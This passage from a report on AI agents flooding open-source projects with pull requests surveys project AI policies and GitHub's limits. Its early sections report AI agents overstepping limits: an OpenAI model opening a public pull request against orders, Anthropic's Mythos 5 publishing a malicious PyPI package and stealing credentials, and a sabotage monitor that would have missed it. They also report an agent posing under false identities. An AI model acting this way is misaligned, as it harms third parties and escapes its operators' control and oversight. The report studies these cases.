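OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other participants had already read it, and six later record submissions cite it. One came from Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same benchmark. The disclosure helped the other participants, and any loss was OpenAI's, since it could no longer choose when to publish the result. This behaviour would have been more serious if the results had contained something confidential.

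The newer model submitted the pull request because it kept trying after the restrictions blocked it, whereas earlier models had given up. The case also shows that a project's ordinary instructions to contributors can prompt an agent to submit something against its operator's wishes. Maintainers write those instructions for people, who would normally know that an employer's orders come first.

After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It trained the model to retain instructions better during long tasks and added a monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause the session. It then restored limited access and said in July that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards in the several weeks since.

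### A malicious package on the Python index

Later in July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, the company behind the Transformers library. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found, including one case that reached the Python community.

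Mythos 5 was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a fictional company's system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, an outside firm, had built the test environment. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

A document in the exercise told the fictional company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist. The agent wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the index most Python users install software from. The package was available for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs packages to scan them for malware. The agent obtained the company's credentials and used them to get into one of its databases.

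Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and thought the models had arguably been reasonable to believe they were in a simulation. It changed its assessment in September, after showing separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely to recognise signs that the system was real. As in AISI's experiments, clearer evidence made the model more willing to acknowledge possible harm but didn't meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had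 interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had acted recklessly. It also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on the model's own statements.

Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. It found that the cyber classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked this attack. But a monitor that checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage would have missed it, because it judged from the reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

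Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on 31 August, attributes these incidents and the one at AISI to poor operational security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions.

| Case | Who ran the agent | Assigned task | What the agent did | Who was affected | Who answered for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matplotlib, February 2026 | An anonymous individual | Fix bugs in scientific software and blog about it | Published an attack on a maintainer | Scott Shambaugh | Nobody by name; the operator posted an unsigned statement |
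| myNetwork, July 2026 | AISI | Solve a simulated hacking challenge | Submitted malware and defended it under false identities | Two developers and Demir | AISI, which disclosed the incident and contacted those affected |
| NanoGPT speedrun, disclosed July 2026 | OpenAI | Work on the benchmark and post results only to Slack | Opened a public pull request | Other participants, who used the idea | OpenAI, which closed the pull request and later paused access |
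| PyPI, disclosed July 2026 | Anthropic, in Irregular's test environment | Find hidden information at a fictional company | Published a malicious package | 15 systems, including a security company's | Anthropic, which notified the company and PyPI |

### Agents outside the laboratory

AISI wrote in August that there was no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. The Matplotlib episode, which involved no malware or false identities, is a partial counterexample if Shambaugh is right that nobody ordered the attack.

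Few other cases have been reported, but this is weak evidence that they are rare, because even organisations with good records have trouble finding them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test runs and missed a fourth break-in, from January, which it found in August. By the end of July, it had reached two of the three organisations affected by the incidents it knew about, and neither had noticed anything. Someone running OpenClaw at home is unlikely to search an agent's records.

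Maintainers can't be expected to fill this gap, because they may not know when they are dealing with an agent. Shambaugh knew because the agent's website identified it as one. The agent at myNetwork posed as two people, and Demir would probably still believe he had caught a human hacker if AISI had not written to him.

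## What rules have projects adopted, and do they work?

A maintainer who can't tell whether a person or an agent sent a pull request can still set rules for the sender. Many projects now do this in an AI policy, a public set of rules on how contributors may use AI. Some keep it in a separate file, often named AI_POLICY.md. Others add a passage to their general contributor guide or to their instruction file for coding agents. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) found 92 separate policy files in the 10,000 most popular active repositories on GitHub. Projects created 84 of them in 2026 and eight in 2025.

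### What the policies demand

The strictest projects accept no AI-generated work. Zig, a programming language, has a "Strict No LLM / No AI Policy" that bans text from large language models (LLMs) in prose as well as code. Immich, a program for storing photos, asks people not to send pull requests generated with an LLM, because its maintainers found that such code needs a lot of back-and-forth. Some of these rules are older than the surge in pull requests from agents. Gentoo, a version of Linux, adopted its policy in April 2024. Rahman and colleagues list it among projects that restrict or reject AI-generated code because of concerns about its origin, its quality or who is responsible for it.

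Raskin and colleagues report that Codeberg, an alternative to GitHub, changed its terms of service to ban contributions generated by language models. The terms apply to every project on the site, so the ban covers more code than any single project's policy could.

Other projects allow AI but require disclosure. The maintainers of Deno, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, tell contributors who use AI tools that "you must disclose this in your PR description". They promise not to penalize AI use, but they reject a pull request if they suspect that the sender has hidden it.

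A third group of projects requires a human in the loop, meaning a person who understands the contribution and answers for it. Rust-analyzer, which helps code editors understand the Rust language, requires someone "who understands the work produced by AI". Shambaugh describes Matplotlib's rule as a "general policy to require a human in the loop for new code contributions", intended to reduce the burden on volunteers. Such a rule already excludes unattended agents, but some projects also ban them explicitly. In its policy, the llama.cpp project, which makes a program for running language models on ordinary computers, directly instructs any agent working without human oversight to stop and to remove llama.cpp from its list of projects to contribute to.

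Some policies depend on the task, the contributor's standing or the number of pull requests the contributor has open. NewPipe, a video app for Android, generally prohibits AI for new features and larger changes. DuckDB, a database, expects people to write their own comments. Mypy, which checks Python code for type errors, closes pull requests "from new contributors that are mostly generated by LLMs with little human input". Kilo Code, a coding agent, asks contributors to have no more than three pull requests open at a time.

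Many policies combine several of these rules, but a few require very little. For example, the maintainers of Gemini Voyager, a browser extension, tell contributors that they don't need to understand every line their agent has written.

### How common is each rule?

*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined the 1,000 most popular active repositories on GitHub and found 118 with an AI policy. The later study by Hora and colleagues covered 2,000 repositories and added 36 well-known projects and organisations, such as the Linux kernel, for a total of 281 policies.

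| Rule | 118 policies | 281 policies |
|---|---:|---:|
| Allows AI help with code | 78% | 83.3% |
| Discourages it (first study) or forbids it (second) | 22% | 14.9% |
| Requires disclosure | 51% | 48.8% |
| Requires a person to understand, review or test the work | 74% | 67.3% |

Hora and colleagues take the higher share of permissive policies as a sign that projects are not becoming more restrictive. This is weak evidence because the two studies classified policies differently. The first counted the social network Mastodon as discouraging AI because its policy read "We generally do not encourage AI-assisted contributions". The second classified policies only as forbidding, permitting or encouraging AI, so a project with wording like Mastodon's could move from the restrictive group to the permissive one without changing its policy. The second study also searched the instruction files that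 projects write for coding agents, and projects with such files are more likely to welcome AI.

Both studies show that most popular projects have no AI policy. The second found a policy in 245 of the 2,000 repositories, or about 12%. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since searching a repository's files can miss rules that a project publishes only on its website.

Most policies allow AI for code, but few allow it for comments, discussions and replies to reviewers. For these, 27.8% of the 281 policies forbid AI, about half as many allow it, and the rest don't mention it. A project may therefore accept a change that Claude wrote but expect the contributor to explain it in their own words.

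### Why projects adopt them

*You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) examines the reasons behind the policies of 209 projects. The researchers combined the 118 policies from the first study with a list compiled by open-source contributors. Claude Code made a first classification, and the researchers then checked every case by hand. They deliberately looked for a wide range of views, so their work shows which reasons exist but not how common each one is.

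The projects wanted to protect maintainers' limited attention, keep someone accountable for each change, and make review conversations worth the effort. They also worried about legal problems and code quality, and wanted newcomers to have a way to learn.

Robles and German connect several of these reasons to the fact that effort no longer filters contributions. Even a poor pull request used to suggest that its sender might be worth teaching, but maintainers now have less reason to assume this.

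Each reason supports a different rule. If a project worries that a model has copied somebody else's code, only a ban or a record of AI use addresses the problem, and good tests don't help. If maintainers are short of time, a limit on the number or size of pull requests makes more sense, because it matters little whether a careless one came from a model or a person. If the project wants newcomers to learn, it can reserve certain tasks for them and allow AI on the rest.

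### What changes after a project adopts a policy?

*Making AI Visible, Not Vanished* (Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich, 2026) analysed 385 policies and looked for their effects. According to a summary by Hora and colleagues, projects that adopted a policy saw more disclosure of AI use, more maintainer engagement and richer review discussions. Rahman and colleagues describe these findings as associations and add that code quality also differed.

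The policies may not have caused these changes. A project usually writes an AI policy when its maintainers are already paying attention to AI contributions, so they might have asked more questions and received more disclosures without a policy. More discussion is also a mixed result for people who are short of time. None of these outcomes measures how much unwanted work arrives, which is what most maintainers complain about.

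A project can have a policy on AI contributions and still receive a lot of unwanted work. Hugging Face's Transformers library welcomes AI-assisted contributions, but they "must be coordinated, scoped, and verified to keep review load manageable". It also had more pull requests flagged as slop than any other project in the study by Raskin and colleagues. This doesn't prove that the policy failed. Transformers is an obvious target for people interested in AI, its maintainers may have tightened the rules because they were getting so many bad pull requests, and labelling a bad pull request is one way of enforcing the rules.

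Maintainers' revisions suggest that the first version of a policy is often inadequate. Maintainers had changed about half of the 92 separate files at least once. Hora and colleagues found 31 revisions with a message that clearly explained the reason. Eight tightened quality controls, seven changed the disclosure rules and five made human responsibility clearer. One maintainer summed up a revision as "gate contributions on evidence, not permission". Some revisions loosen the rules. NetBox, a program for documenting computer networks, replaced its ban on AI-generated pull requests with guidance for agents.

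Most penalties in the policies take effect only after an unwanted pull request has arrived. Hora and colleagues counted 188 measures against AI slop, including 91 that involved closing pull requests with little or no review and 39 that involved banning or blocking users. A written rule lets maintainers close pull requests faster because they can point to it instead of arguing each case, but it doesn't stop other people from submitting unwanted ones. Three projects had stopped accepting outside pull requests altogether, using the kind of setting GitHub now offers.

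### Why disclosure rules miss careless senders

Disclosure of AI use is useful when the sender is honest. It warns the reviewer that the contributor may not understand every part of the change. It also gives the project somewhere to start looking if a model turns out to have reproduced copyrighted code.

Projects disagree about how contributors should disclose AI use, so following one project's rule can mean breaking another's. Apache Kafka, which moves data between programs, accepts a "Co-Authored-By" line in the commit message, which coding agents often add automatically. RustPython forbids that line and asks for one that begins "Assisted-by". Requests, a widely used Python library, tells contributors to remove any line that credits an AI as co-author. The Linux kernel has stopped requiring the model's name, to avoid free advertising for the companies that sell the models.

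Many rules apply only when AI wrote a "significant" or "substantial" part of the work, but they don't define either word. The Godot game engine project, by contrast, presumes that a change of fewer than 15 lines is trivial. But contributors can apply such a threshold only if they know which lines the model wrote.

A bigger weakness is that a disclosure rule depends on the sender's honesty. curl's question about AI use worked for only three or four reports, and senders disclosed AI use at the outset in 13.9% of the pull requests that maintainers flagged as slop. The second figure includes projects that never asked, so it doesn't measure compliance, but it shows that maintainers can't rely on disclosure to find the worst submissions.

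Some senders never read the policy. Those who do read it may have a reason to hide their AI use, as an invented example shows. Suppose a pull request has a 50% chance of being merged if the maintainer thinks a person wrote it and 35% if the sender discloses AI use. The maintainer rejects any hidden AI use that they recognise. If *q* is the chance of being recognised, hiding is the better choice for the sender whenever

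(1 − *q*) × 50% > 35%,

which is true if *q* is below 30%. A maintainer who recognises one hidden case in four would still leave senders better off hiding it.

Deno promises no penalty to try to close the gap between the 50% and the 35%. But a project can't guarantee that its reviewers will be equally receptive to AI-written code, and the survey by Rahman and colleagues suggests many are not. The threat of a ban doesn't help much either, since most accounts behind flagged pull requests sent only one.

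Disclosure rules also work best against agents that make no attempt to hide. Without its website, MJ Rathbun might have received a normal review.

Instructions addressed to agents, like those of llama.cpp, could stop some of them. Agents do read project files, and the OpenAI agent that opened a pull request was following a benchmark's instructions to participants. But it disobeyed its own orders by doing so, and an operator can tell an agent to disregard a project's instructions. Hora and colleagues assume that agents will read such instructions, and they leave to later research whether contributors follow the policies.

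A complete ban also depends on contributors' honesty. It keeps away people who would have used AI carefully, while careless senders may not have read it. It still saves maintainers some work, because they can close a pull request without reviewing it if they recognise the code as AI-generated.

### Rules that require the sender to do something

Rules are harder to evade when maintainers can check compliance. LeadDev's *Open source has a big AI slop problem* (2026) reports that curl has had less trouble with slop in pull requests than in security reports. Stenberg suspects this is because curl has extensive automated tests and nobody looks at a pull request that fails them. The tests don't depend on the sender admitting to AI use, and they apply equally to bad code written by hand. But agents can run tests and keep editing until they pass, so the tests filter out broken code but not code that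 is pointless or badly designed.

Steve Ruiz, founder of the drawing tool tldraw, found another check by accident. Tldraw is not open source, but it keeps its code on GitHub and used to accept outside changes from people who signed a contributor licence agreement, a contract giving the company rights to their code. In late 2025 Ruiz noticed that people who appeared to have put a lot of work into a pull request never came back to sign. He took this to mean that they had handed the whole job to an AI tool. Asking for a signature or an answer to a question shows whether anybody is paying attention to the pull request.

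Despite the agreement, he still had to deal with what had already arrived, and he eventually wrote a script to close every pull request from outside contributors. The check may also become less useful as agents improve. The agent that attacked myNetwork answered objections and created a second account, so it could presumably have filled in a form.

Vitest, a JavaScript testing tool, has a milder rule. Its maintainers label a pull request "maybe automated" if it seems to come entirely from an agent, and the pull request closes automatically after three days unless a person responds.

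### Should maintainers judge the code or the contributor?

MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh contained a serious argument that correct code should be merged whoever wrote it. A faster function benefits Matplotlib's users equally whether a student or an agent submitted it, and they lose that benefit if the project rejects the change because of its author.

Rules about who may contribute can also be unfair to people. Rahman and colleagues cite Terrell and colleagues, who found that pull request acceptance varied with the contributor's status in the project and with whether their gender was identifiable. A reviewer who looks only at the code has less opportunity to be biased.

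One argument for reserving some work for people is that review also teaches them. Matplotlib had set aside for beginners an issue whose fix would make a function slightly faster. It mainly wanted a new contributor who would learn how the project worked and perhaps return.

This argument is convincing for beginners' tasks but supports a fairly narrow rule. Projects wouldn't leave a dangerous security flaw open for a student to practise on. The argument is also weaker when a person directs the agent, reads the review and learns from it. Hora and colleagues found two revisions that banned AI on issues labelled as easy and supplied with instructions. This protects beginners' tasks without restricting AI in the rest of the project.

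Another reply is that somebody must be responsible for the code after the merge. If it fails on an unusual computer six months later, the maintainers may need to know why its author chose that approach. But many human contributors have also moved on by then, and a project that insisted on long-term responsibility would have to turn away many one-time contributors. Maintainers can at least ask a human contributor about the change during the review, and that person can confirm where the code came from.

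Judging only the code is difficult in practice because nobody knows whether it is correct until someone has checked it. Matplotlib's maintainers needed further discussion to decide that MJ Rathbun's change was not worth merging, and a project can't spend that much time on every stranger's pull request. Information about the contributor helps maintainers decide which pull requests to read.

One objection was that a human beginner would have wasted their time too. Iori, a reader of Shambaugh's post, replied that the maintainers could at least have given a human feedback to learn from. Both points are right about this case. Matplotlib should have examined the issue more carefully before offering it to beginners, but that doesn't mean the project owed an agent a technical review.

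Most policies allow AI-written code if a person understands it and will discuss it. A developer who uses a model and checks the result can meet this condition, but an agent running the same model unattended can't, even if its code is good. Because these policies judge both the code and the person submitting it, people who disagree about which should count are closer than they seem.

### What reviewers look for

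In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 239 reviewers reported how they apply this in practice. About 78% had already reviewed at least ten pull requests that they believed AI had largely written. The researchers asked how likely they were to accept eight kinds of change without further explanation if the automated checks had passed. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely" for five of them.

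| Kind of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| New tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Reorganised code that should behave as before | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance improvement | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

Reviewers trusted AI-written code less in every category. The gap was widest for reorganised code, where a mistake can change the program's behaviour without any test failing. The questions probably exaggerate the difference, because the one about AI always came second, which encouraged reviewers to compare the two, and its wording emphasised human explanation more.

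MJ Rathbun had submitted a performance improvement. Fewer than a quarter of the reviewers would probably have accepted such a change from a human without asking for more, so most contributors would have needed to do more than pass the tests.

The reviewers also chose from a list of conditions they set before reading an AI-written pull request in detail. Two thirds wanted the tests to pass, 56.9% wanted a clear description or purpose, and 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Only 19.2% said they applied the same conditions to everyone. The most common reason for postponing or skipping a pull request, selected by 64.9%, was a vague, generic description that seemed AI-generated. About half would put off a very large change that the sender had not split up, or one that changed the program's behaviour without adding tests.

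The researchers asked reviewers what rule they would add for their own team. Some wanted evidence suited to the type of change, such as a trial run and an undo plan for a database change, or a screenshot for a change to what users see. Rahman and colleagues consider disclosure alone too weak and want contributors to record what AI generated, what a person revised, which tests someone ran and who will maintain the result. An agent could fabricate such a record, but it gives reviewers tests to repeat and revisions to ask about, unlike a bare statement that the sender used AI.

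Reviewers prefer gentler measures than the written policies do. If they suspected that a newcomer had sent AI output without intending to stay, 55.6% would ask the person to demonstrate understanding before the review, and 38.1% would want them to discuss the issue first. Only 12.6% would close a pull request that appeared to be unmodified AI output, although closing is the most common measure in the policies.

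Rahman and colleagues suggest that individuals may prefer to give people a chance, while busy projects need a faster procedure. Respondents may also have described themselves as more patient than they are. Many were recruited from mature projects, and their voluntary answers about a hypothetical newcomer don't show how they handle bad pull requests when they receive many in a week.

### What happens to newcomers

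An inexperienced person can easily be mistaken for a careless AI user. Both may misunderstand the project, describe a small change at length or solve a problem nobody has. Several policies let maintainers act on appearance alone. Deno rejects pull requests on suspicion of hidden AI use, and the maintainers of rqlite, a database, may close without comment anything that "appears to be" AI slop.

The share of accusations that are false depends on how much AI slop a project receives as well as on the maintainer's judgement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a maintainer recognises 80% of careless AI pull requests and wrongly suspects 10% of the others. If 50 of 100 pull requests from strangers are careless AI work, the maintainer accuses 40 people correctly and five wrongly, so 11% of the accusations are false. If only ten of the 100 are careless AI work, the maintainer accuses eight people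 correctly and nine wrongly, so more than half of the accusations are false. A project that receives little slop but copies the habits of an overwhelmed one may therefore drive away more sincere people than careless ones. Nobody knows the actual error rate, partly because wrongly accused beginners may leave without protesting.

Rules about comments carry a similar risk for people who are not confident in English. DuckDB's maintainers may hide comments that they believe AI wrote. They could hide an explanation from someone who understood the code and used a chatbot to correct the grammar. Directus, another database tool, avoids this by letting contributors use AI to draft, refine or translate what they write.

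Newcomers may also receive less teaching even when nobody accuses them of anything. Among reviewers who described how their communication had changed, more than a quarter said they were more direct or mentored less when a pull request was AI-written. One had stopped writing long educational comments on what looked like unmodified AI output. The reviewer still helped "genuine newcomers", but first asked them to show that they understood the change.

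It is reasonable to ask contributors to test their changes and answer questions, and the survey suggests that newcomers can meet such conditions without a reputation. A professional response to the first feedback would strongly influence 82.4% of the reviewers, and evidence of testing would influence 81.2% as strongly. Only 23.4% would give that much weight to an active GitHub profile, which a first-time contributor can't build quickly. Rules that restrict all new contributors, or accept only people whom existing members vouch for, deny newcomers the chance to show that they can test their work and respond well. LeadDev warns that networks of trust and cash deposits could harm junior developers, who already struggle to get started.

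The harm from a false accusation also depends on what the project does next. Vitest's rule lets a person mistaken for a bot reply within three days and continue. If a rule allows a permanent ban or a public list of offenders, the mistake may also affect how other projects treat that person. Ghostty, a terminal program, keeps such a list and invites other projects to use it.

Ruiz suspects that most of the bad pull requests at tldraw came from misguided students, so the careless senders and the newcomers may often be the same people. He wonders whether outside code is still worth accepting. Outsiders could instead find and describe problems, and maintainers, who know the code better, could direct AI tools to fix them. Maintainers would no longer have to read strangers' code. Outsiders would still contribute, since a good description is useful in itself, as Shambaugh's work on the Matplotlib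 issue shows. But fewer people would learn a project's code well enough to maintain it. Jason Brooks, a manager in Red Hat's open-source office, told LeadDev that even the largest projects already had trouble moving people into senior roles before AI tools arrived.

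## What can hosting platforms do to limit unwanted submissions?

A hosting platform can block a submission before anyone reads it, whereas a maintainer has to enforce a written AI policy by hand, usually after reading at least part of the pull request. GitHub lets maintainers limit who can comment, open issues or open pull requests, for periods between 24 hours and six months, according to its *Limiting interactions in your repository*. In 2026 it added optional controls with no time limit.

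| Control | Available since | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Turning pull requests off | 13 February 2026 | Nobody can open a pull request or see existing ones |
| Restricting pull requests to collaborators | 13 February 2026 | Only people with write access can open one, though everyone can read and comment |
| Cap on open pull requests | 17 June 2026 | Limits how many each person without write access can have open in the repository at once |
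| Bypass list | 17 June 2026 | Exempts up to 100 named people from the cap |
| Restricting issues to collaborators | Late June 2026 | Only people with write access can open an issue |
| Archiving | 16 July 2026 | Closes and locks a pull request and hides it from everyone except the repository's administrators |
| Automatic exemptions | 28 October 2026 | Exempts accounts from the cap if they reach a chosen age or number of merged pull requests |

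Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026) describes the issue setting. The details of the October exemptions come from Pipeline Mag's *Open Source Triages AI Slop by Sender, Not Code, and Newcomers Pay* (2026), which is labelled as AI-generated and links to GitHub's announcement. Since August, an organisation has also been able to set the cap for all its repositories in one place, as GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026) explains.

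### Thirty pull requests in a day

In a GitHub discussion, one commenter gave the example of a person who had never contributed to a project and suddenly opened 30 pull requests. Kravets (2026) quotes the comment in *GitHub gives maintainers a throttle for the AI pull request surge*, a post on the blog of CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review. Suppose an unattended agent that has never contributed to a project opens 30 pull requests there in one day, using an account without write access that its operator opened years ago.

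If a project turns off pull requests, neither AI agents nor human contributors can submit them, and the project's own developers can't use them to review each other's work. GitHub (2026) recommended this setting for mirrors, which are copies of code developed elsewhere, and for projects that want to publish code without managing contributions.

Restricting pull requests to collaborators also stops all 30 and lets the project's developers continue as before. But it shuts out first-time contributors and regular contributors without write access. The agent can still open 30 issues unless the project restricts those too, which would prevent ordinary users from reporting bugs there.

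A cap of three open pull requests stops an agent from opening a fourth until one is closed. This limits how many are open at once but not how many arrive in a day, because the agent can open another each time a maintainer closes one. If each stays open for six hours, about the median for flagged pull requests that projects didn't merge, the agent can send 12 in a day. It could also close its own pull requests to make room. A maintainer who takes a week to respond would see only three in that time, as long as the agent leaves them open.

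The agent could also submit all 30 as drafts, which don't count towards the cap. When a developer pointed this out, GitHub's Camilla Moraes replied that maintainers can filter drafts out of their review list and that GitHub might reconsider. An operator could also spread the 30 over ten accounts. One of the temporary limits would delay that slightly, because it blocks newcomers whose accounts are less than 24 hours old.

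The cap does not affect a newcomer with a single fix. It stops productive outsiders whose earlier pull requests are still waiting for review, so it is hardest on them in projects that are slow to respond. A maintainer can add them to the bypass list, but then the cap would not apply if someone hijacked one of their accounts. Choinière (2026), in *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, told other developers of the mapping software GRASS that he had left the list empty for this reason.

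The automatic exemptions could let the agent bypass the cap. If the project exempts accounts more than a year old, the operator's old account qualifies immediately, and all 30 pull requests arrive. This can happen with human senders too. *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* (Neil, 2026) describes a contributor whose GitHub profile had been almost empty from late 2018 until a couple of weeks earlier. Exempting people with several merged pull requests is safer, because a maintainer has at least accepted their work before. Newcomers without an exemption can still open pull requests up to the cap, so Pipeline Mag's description of sender-based filters as a tax on newcomers is too strong for this setting.

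Archiving only helps after the pull requests have arrived. According to GitHub's *Repository admins can archive pull requests* (2026), an administrator can select all 30 and hide them together, and anyone else who follows a link to one gets a "not found" error. The rule makes no exception for authors, so if an administrator archives a newcomer's work by mistake, the newcomer presumably can't see it or object in the thread. The administrator can unarchive the pull request, but GitHub's *Archive pull requests* says it stays closed and locked until someone reopens it.

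Archiving also removes a public record. If Matplotlib had archived MJ Rathbun's pull request, the agent's blog post would have stayed online, but Shambaugh's explanation would have disappeared from view. He noticed that people who read the whole thread were less likely to side with the agent.

### What the cap can and cannot catch

A per-account cap on pull requests helps more when a few accounts send most of a project's unwanted pull requests than when many accounts send one each. At Click, 256 accounts sent the 291 flagged pull requests, so even a cap of one would have stopped at most 35 of them, or 12%.

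*Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) reports that one account opened 12 pull requests in less than three hours on Apache DataFusion, a database query engine. DataFusion later adopted a cap of three open pull requests per account, which would have blocked nine of the 12 unless the sender had used drafts or closed some.

Even so, DataFusion's backlog grew from about 300 open pull requests in the summer to 500 by mid-October, and Lamb wrote on 1 December that it was still growing. It might have grown faster without the per-person cap. But such a cap does little about a rise in the number of contributors, and the number of accounts opening their first DataFusion pull request each month more than tripled between June and October.

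GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* quotes other maintainers who are pleased with the cap. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, a program for building agents, said it had made his team want to review pull requests again. Vincent Koc of OpenClaw said his project had needed to build its own bots to fight spam. OpenClaw is the software behind MJ Rathbun, so its makers have the same problem as other maintainers. GitHub chose the quotations, and the post gives no figures on how the cap changed anyone's workload.

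A per-repository cap on pull requests does not stop an agent that sends one pull request to each of 30 projects, because each maintainer sees only one ordinary-looking contribution. Lamb found several accounts that had sent pull requests to more than 20 repositories within 30 days, and some accounts had submitted over 500 in all. GitHub admits that a cap in each repository "does nothing" about this, and in June it was still exploring limits that would work across repositories. Only the platform can set such a limit, since no single project's maintainers can see everything an account sends. It would have to make exceptions for people who legitimately work on many projects.

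### Automatic triage

Maintainers can also have a script examine each new pull request and label, rank or close it. Many projects supply a description template that asks for the related issue, a summary of the change and the tests the contributor ran, and a simple script can reject pull requests that leave parts of it blank.

In February GitHub said it was exploring a rule that contributors must link an issue before opening a pull request. The rule would block people who invent a problem to solve, but two thirds of the flagged pull requests that Raskin and colleagues studied already referred to an issue. GitHub was also considering a tool that compares each contribution with the project's guidelines and suggests which contributions to read first.

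Agents can easily fill in a template, and they can make up test results, as the sender of curl's false HTTP/3 report apparently did with debugger output. Running the tests provides better evidence. DataFusion used to run them on capacity that GitHub provides to the Apache Software Foundation, but the autumn's pull requests led to days when jobs waited more than seven hours to start. The project now runs the tests in each contributor's fork, using that person's allowance, so thirty pull requests from one agent no longer delay everyone else's tests. The wait on the project's own repository has fallen to minutes.

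But Lamb still sees a lot of AI-generated code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem or one that nobody has. Scripts can't easily detect this, which may be why some projects use them to check the sender instead. According to Pipeline Mag, a bot at Transformers flags new GitHub accounts and accounts that have copied an unusually high number of repositories within 24 hours. The check for copying would probably catch an agent preparing to send pull requests to 30 projects, but the check for new accounts also flags any student who has just joined GitHub.

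DataFusion uses a script to label some senders "Prolific Author". Maintainers close a labelled sender's pull requests if the sender leaves review comments unanswered or replies with unedited agent output. This gives a busy human contributor a chance to respond. Electron, a toolkit for building desktop programs, has a bot that closes pull requests, but people can resubmit if the bot made a mistake.

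Anyone choosing between these methods would want to know how many good contributions each one rejects and how many bad ones it misses. Pipeline Mag reports that nobody has compared judging the sender with judging the code. Treude and Baltes reviewed 50 documents on alternatives and additions to pull requests, and none of the measurements in them tested whether a proposed mechanism improves review. Raskin and colleagues counted pull requests that maintainers or bots had flagged, but that count doesn't show how many the bots flagged wrongly.

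To measure this itself, a project could let its script label pull requests for a month without closing any, then have maintainers read a random sample of both labelled and unlabelled ones without seeing the labels. This would take review time, which such projects lack.

### Vouching for new contributors

A project can let people it trusts decide who may contribute, instead of judging accounts by their age or activity. Mitchell Hashimoto, who created Ghostty, built a system called Vouch in which a trusted maintainer must vouch for a contributor before that person can take part. Ghostty automatically closes pull requests from anyone who hasn't been vouched for. In its February post, GitHub called the system experimental and compared it with older ones, including the chain of sign-offs in the Linux kernel.

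All 30 of the agent's pull requests would close without a maintainer reading them, and so would a newcomer's careful first fix. The newcomer first has to discuss the idea and persuade a maintainer that they understand it, which takes the maintainer much less time than reading 1,000 lines of code. However, the agent at myNetwork argued convincingly enough to make a human reviewer doubt himself, so a written conversation does not reliably prove that the contributor is a person.

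Vouching also applies to an account rather than to each contribution. A trusted contributor can later connect an agent to the same account, and the project can withdraw its trust only after somebody notices this.

Recommendations most help people who already know someone in the project. A student at a university with several open-source developers, for example, has an easier start than one who works alone. GitHub's exemption for people with merged pull requests doesn't require a connection, because it relies on work the project has already accepted.

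### Does GitHub profit from the problem?

GitHub sells Copilot, which includes an agent that can open pull requests. In September it added GPT-6 Astra, which it advertises for long, autonomous coding tasks. GitHub therefore earns money from agents that write code and also offers maintainers tools to block some of that code.

GitHub's conflict of interest is real, but it's hard to say how much of the problem it explains. Copilot accounted for about 12% of the closed agent pull requests in the popular projects that Nakashima and colleagues examined, and OpenAI's Codex for about two thirds. Those figures are from 2025 and include useful pull requests. Someone who uses Codex to contribute to a public project pays OpenAI and may pay GitHub nothing, while GitHub has to store the pull request and often run its tests. Kravets writes that GitHub began a plan in October 2025 to increase its capacity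 tenfold, and by February was preparing for thirty times its current scale. GitHub attributes much of this growth to agents, so it also has reason to limit worthless traffic.

Some critics think GitHub's controls target the wrong people. One commenter called the February settings "anti-OSS" (against open-source software) because they shut out new members. The commenter wanted GitHub to detect agents' pull requests and let projects block only those. Visual Studio Magazine found no direct reply from GitHub's staff. GitHub's own Copilot agent would be among the easiest to block because it has a bot account, but such a filter would miss an agent that uses a person's account and leaves no sign of automation.

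GitHub defends its controls by saying that most contributors act in good faith, that the controls are optional, and that projects need a middle ground between accepting everything and accepting nothing. It also counts pull requests from Copilot and other agents towards the user's cap. This answers the complaint that GitHub favours its own agent, but not the complaint that it profits from agents.

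Neil also objects to GitHub's design. The site shows contributors' pictures on project pages, announces their work to followers and displays a daily activity graph on each profile. Recruiters look at these, so people have a reason to collect contributions to projects they don't use. GitHub partly conceded the point in February, when it wrote that its idea of a contribution still "leans heavily toward code authorship" and that it wanted to explore giving more credit for other work, such as sorting issues. That might reduce the incentive to send careless code, though people can also use agents to comment on issues.

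### Charging a deposit

Platforms could require a small deposit with each pull request and refund it unless the maintainer judged the submission careless. This would make it expensive to send many careless pull requests. Stenberg considered a similar fee for curl's security reports.

If the deposit is $5 and projects keep it for 90% of the agent's 30 pull requests, the operator loses $135 that day. Unlike GitHub's cap, the deposit has the same effect if the agent spreads its pull requests over 30 projects. It would also discourage an operator from leaving an agent unattended for weeks, since every day like this would cost money.

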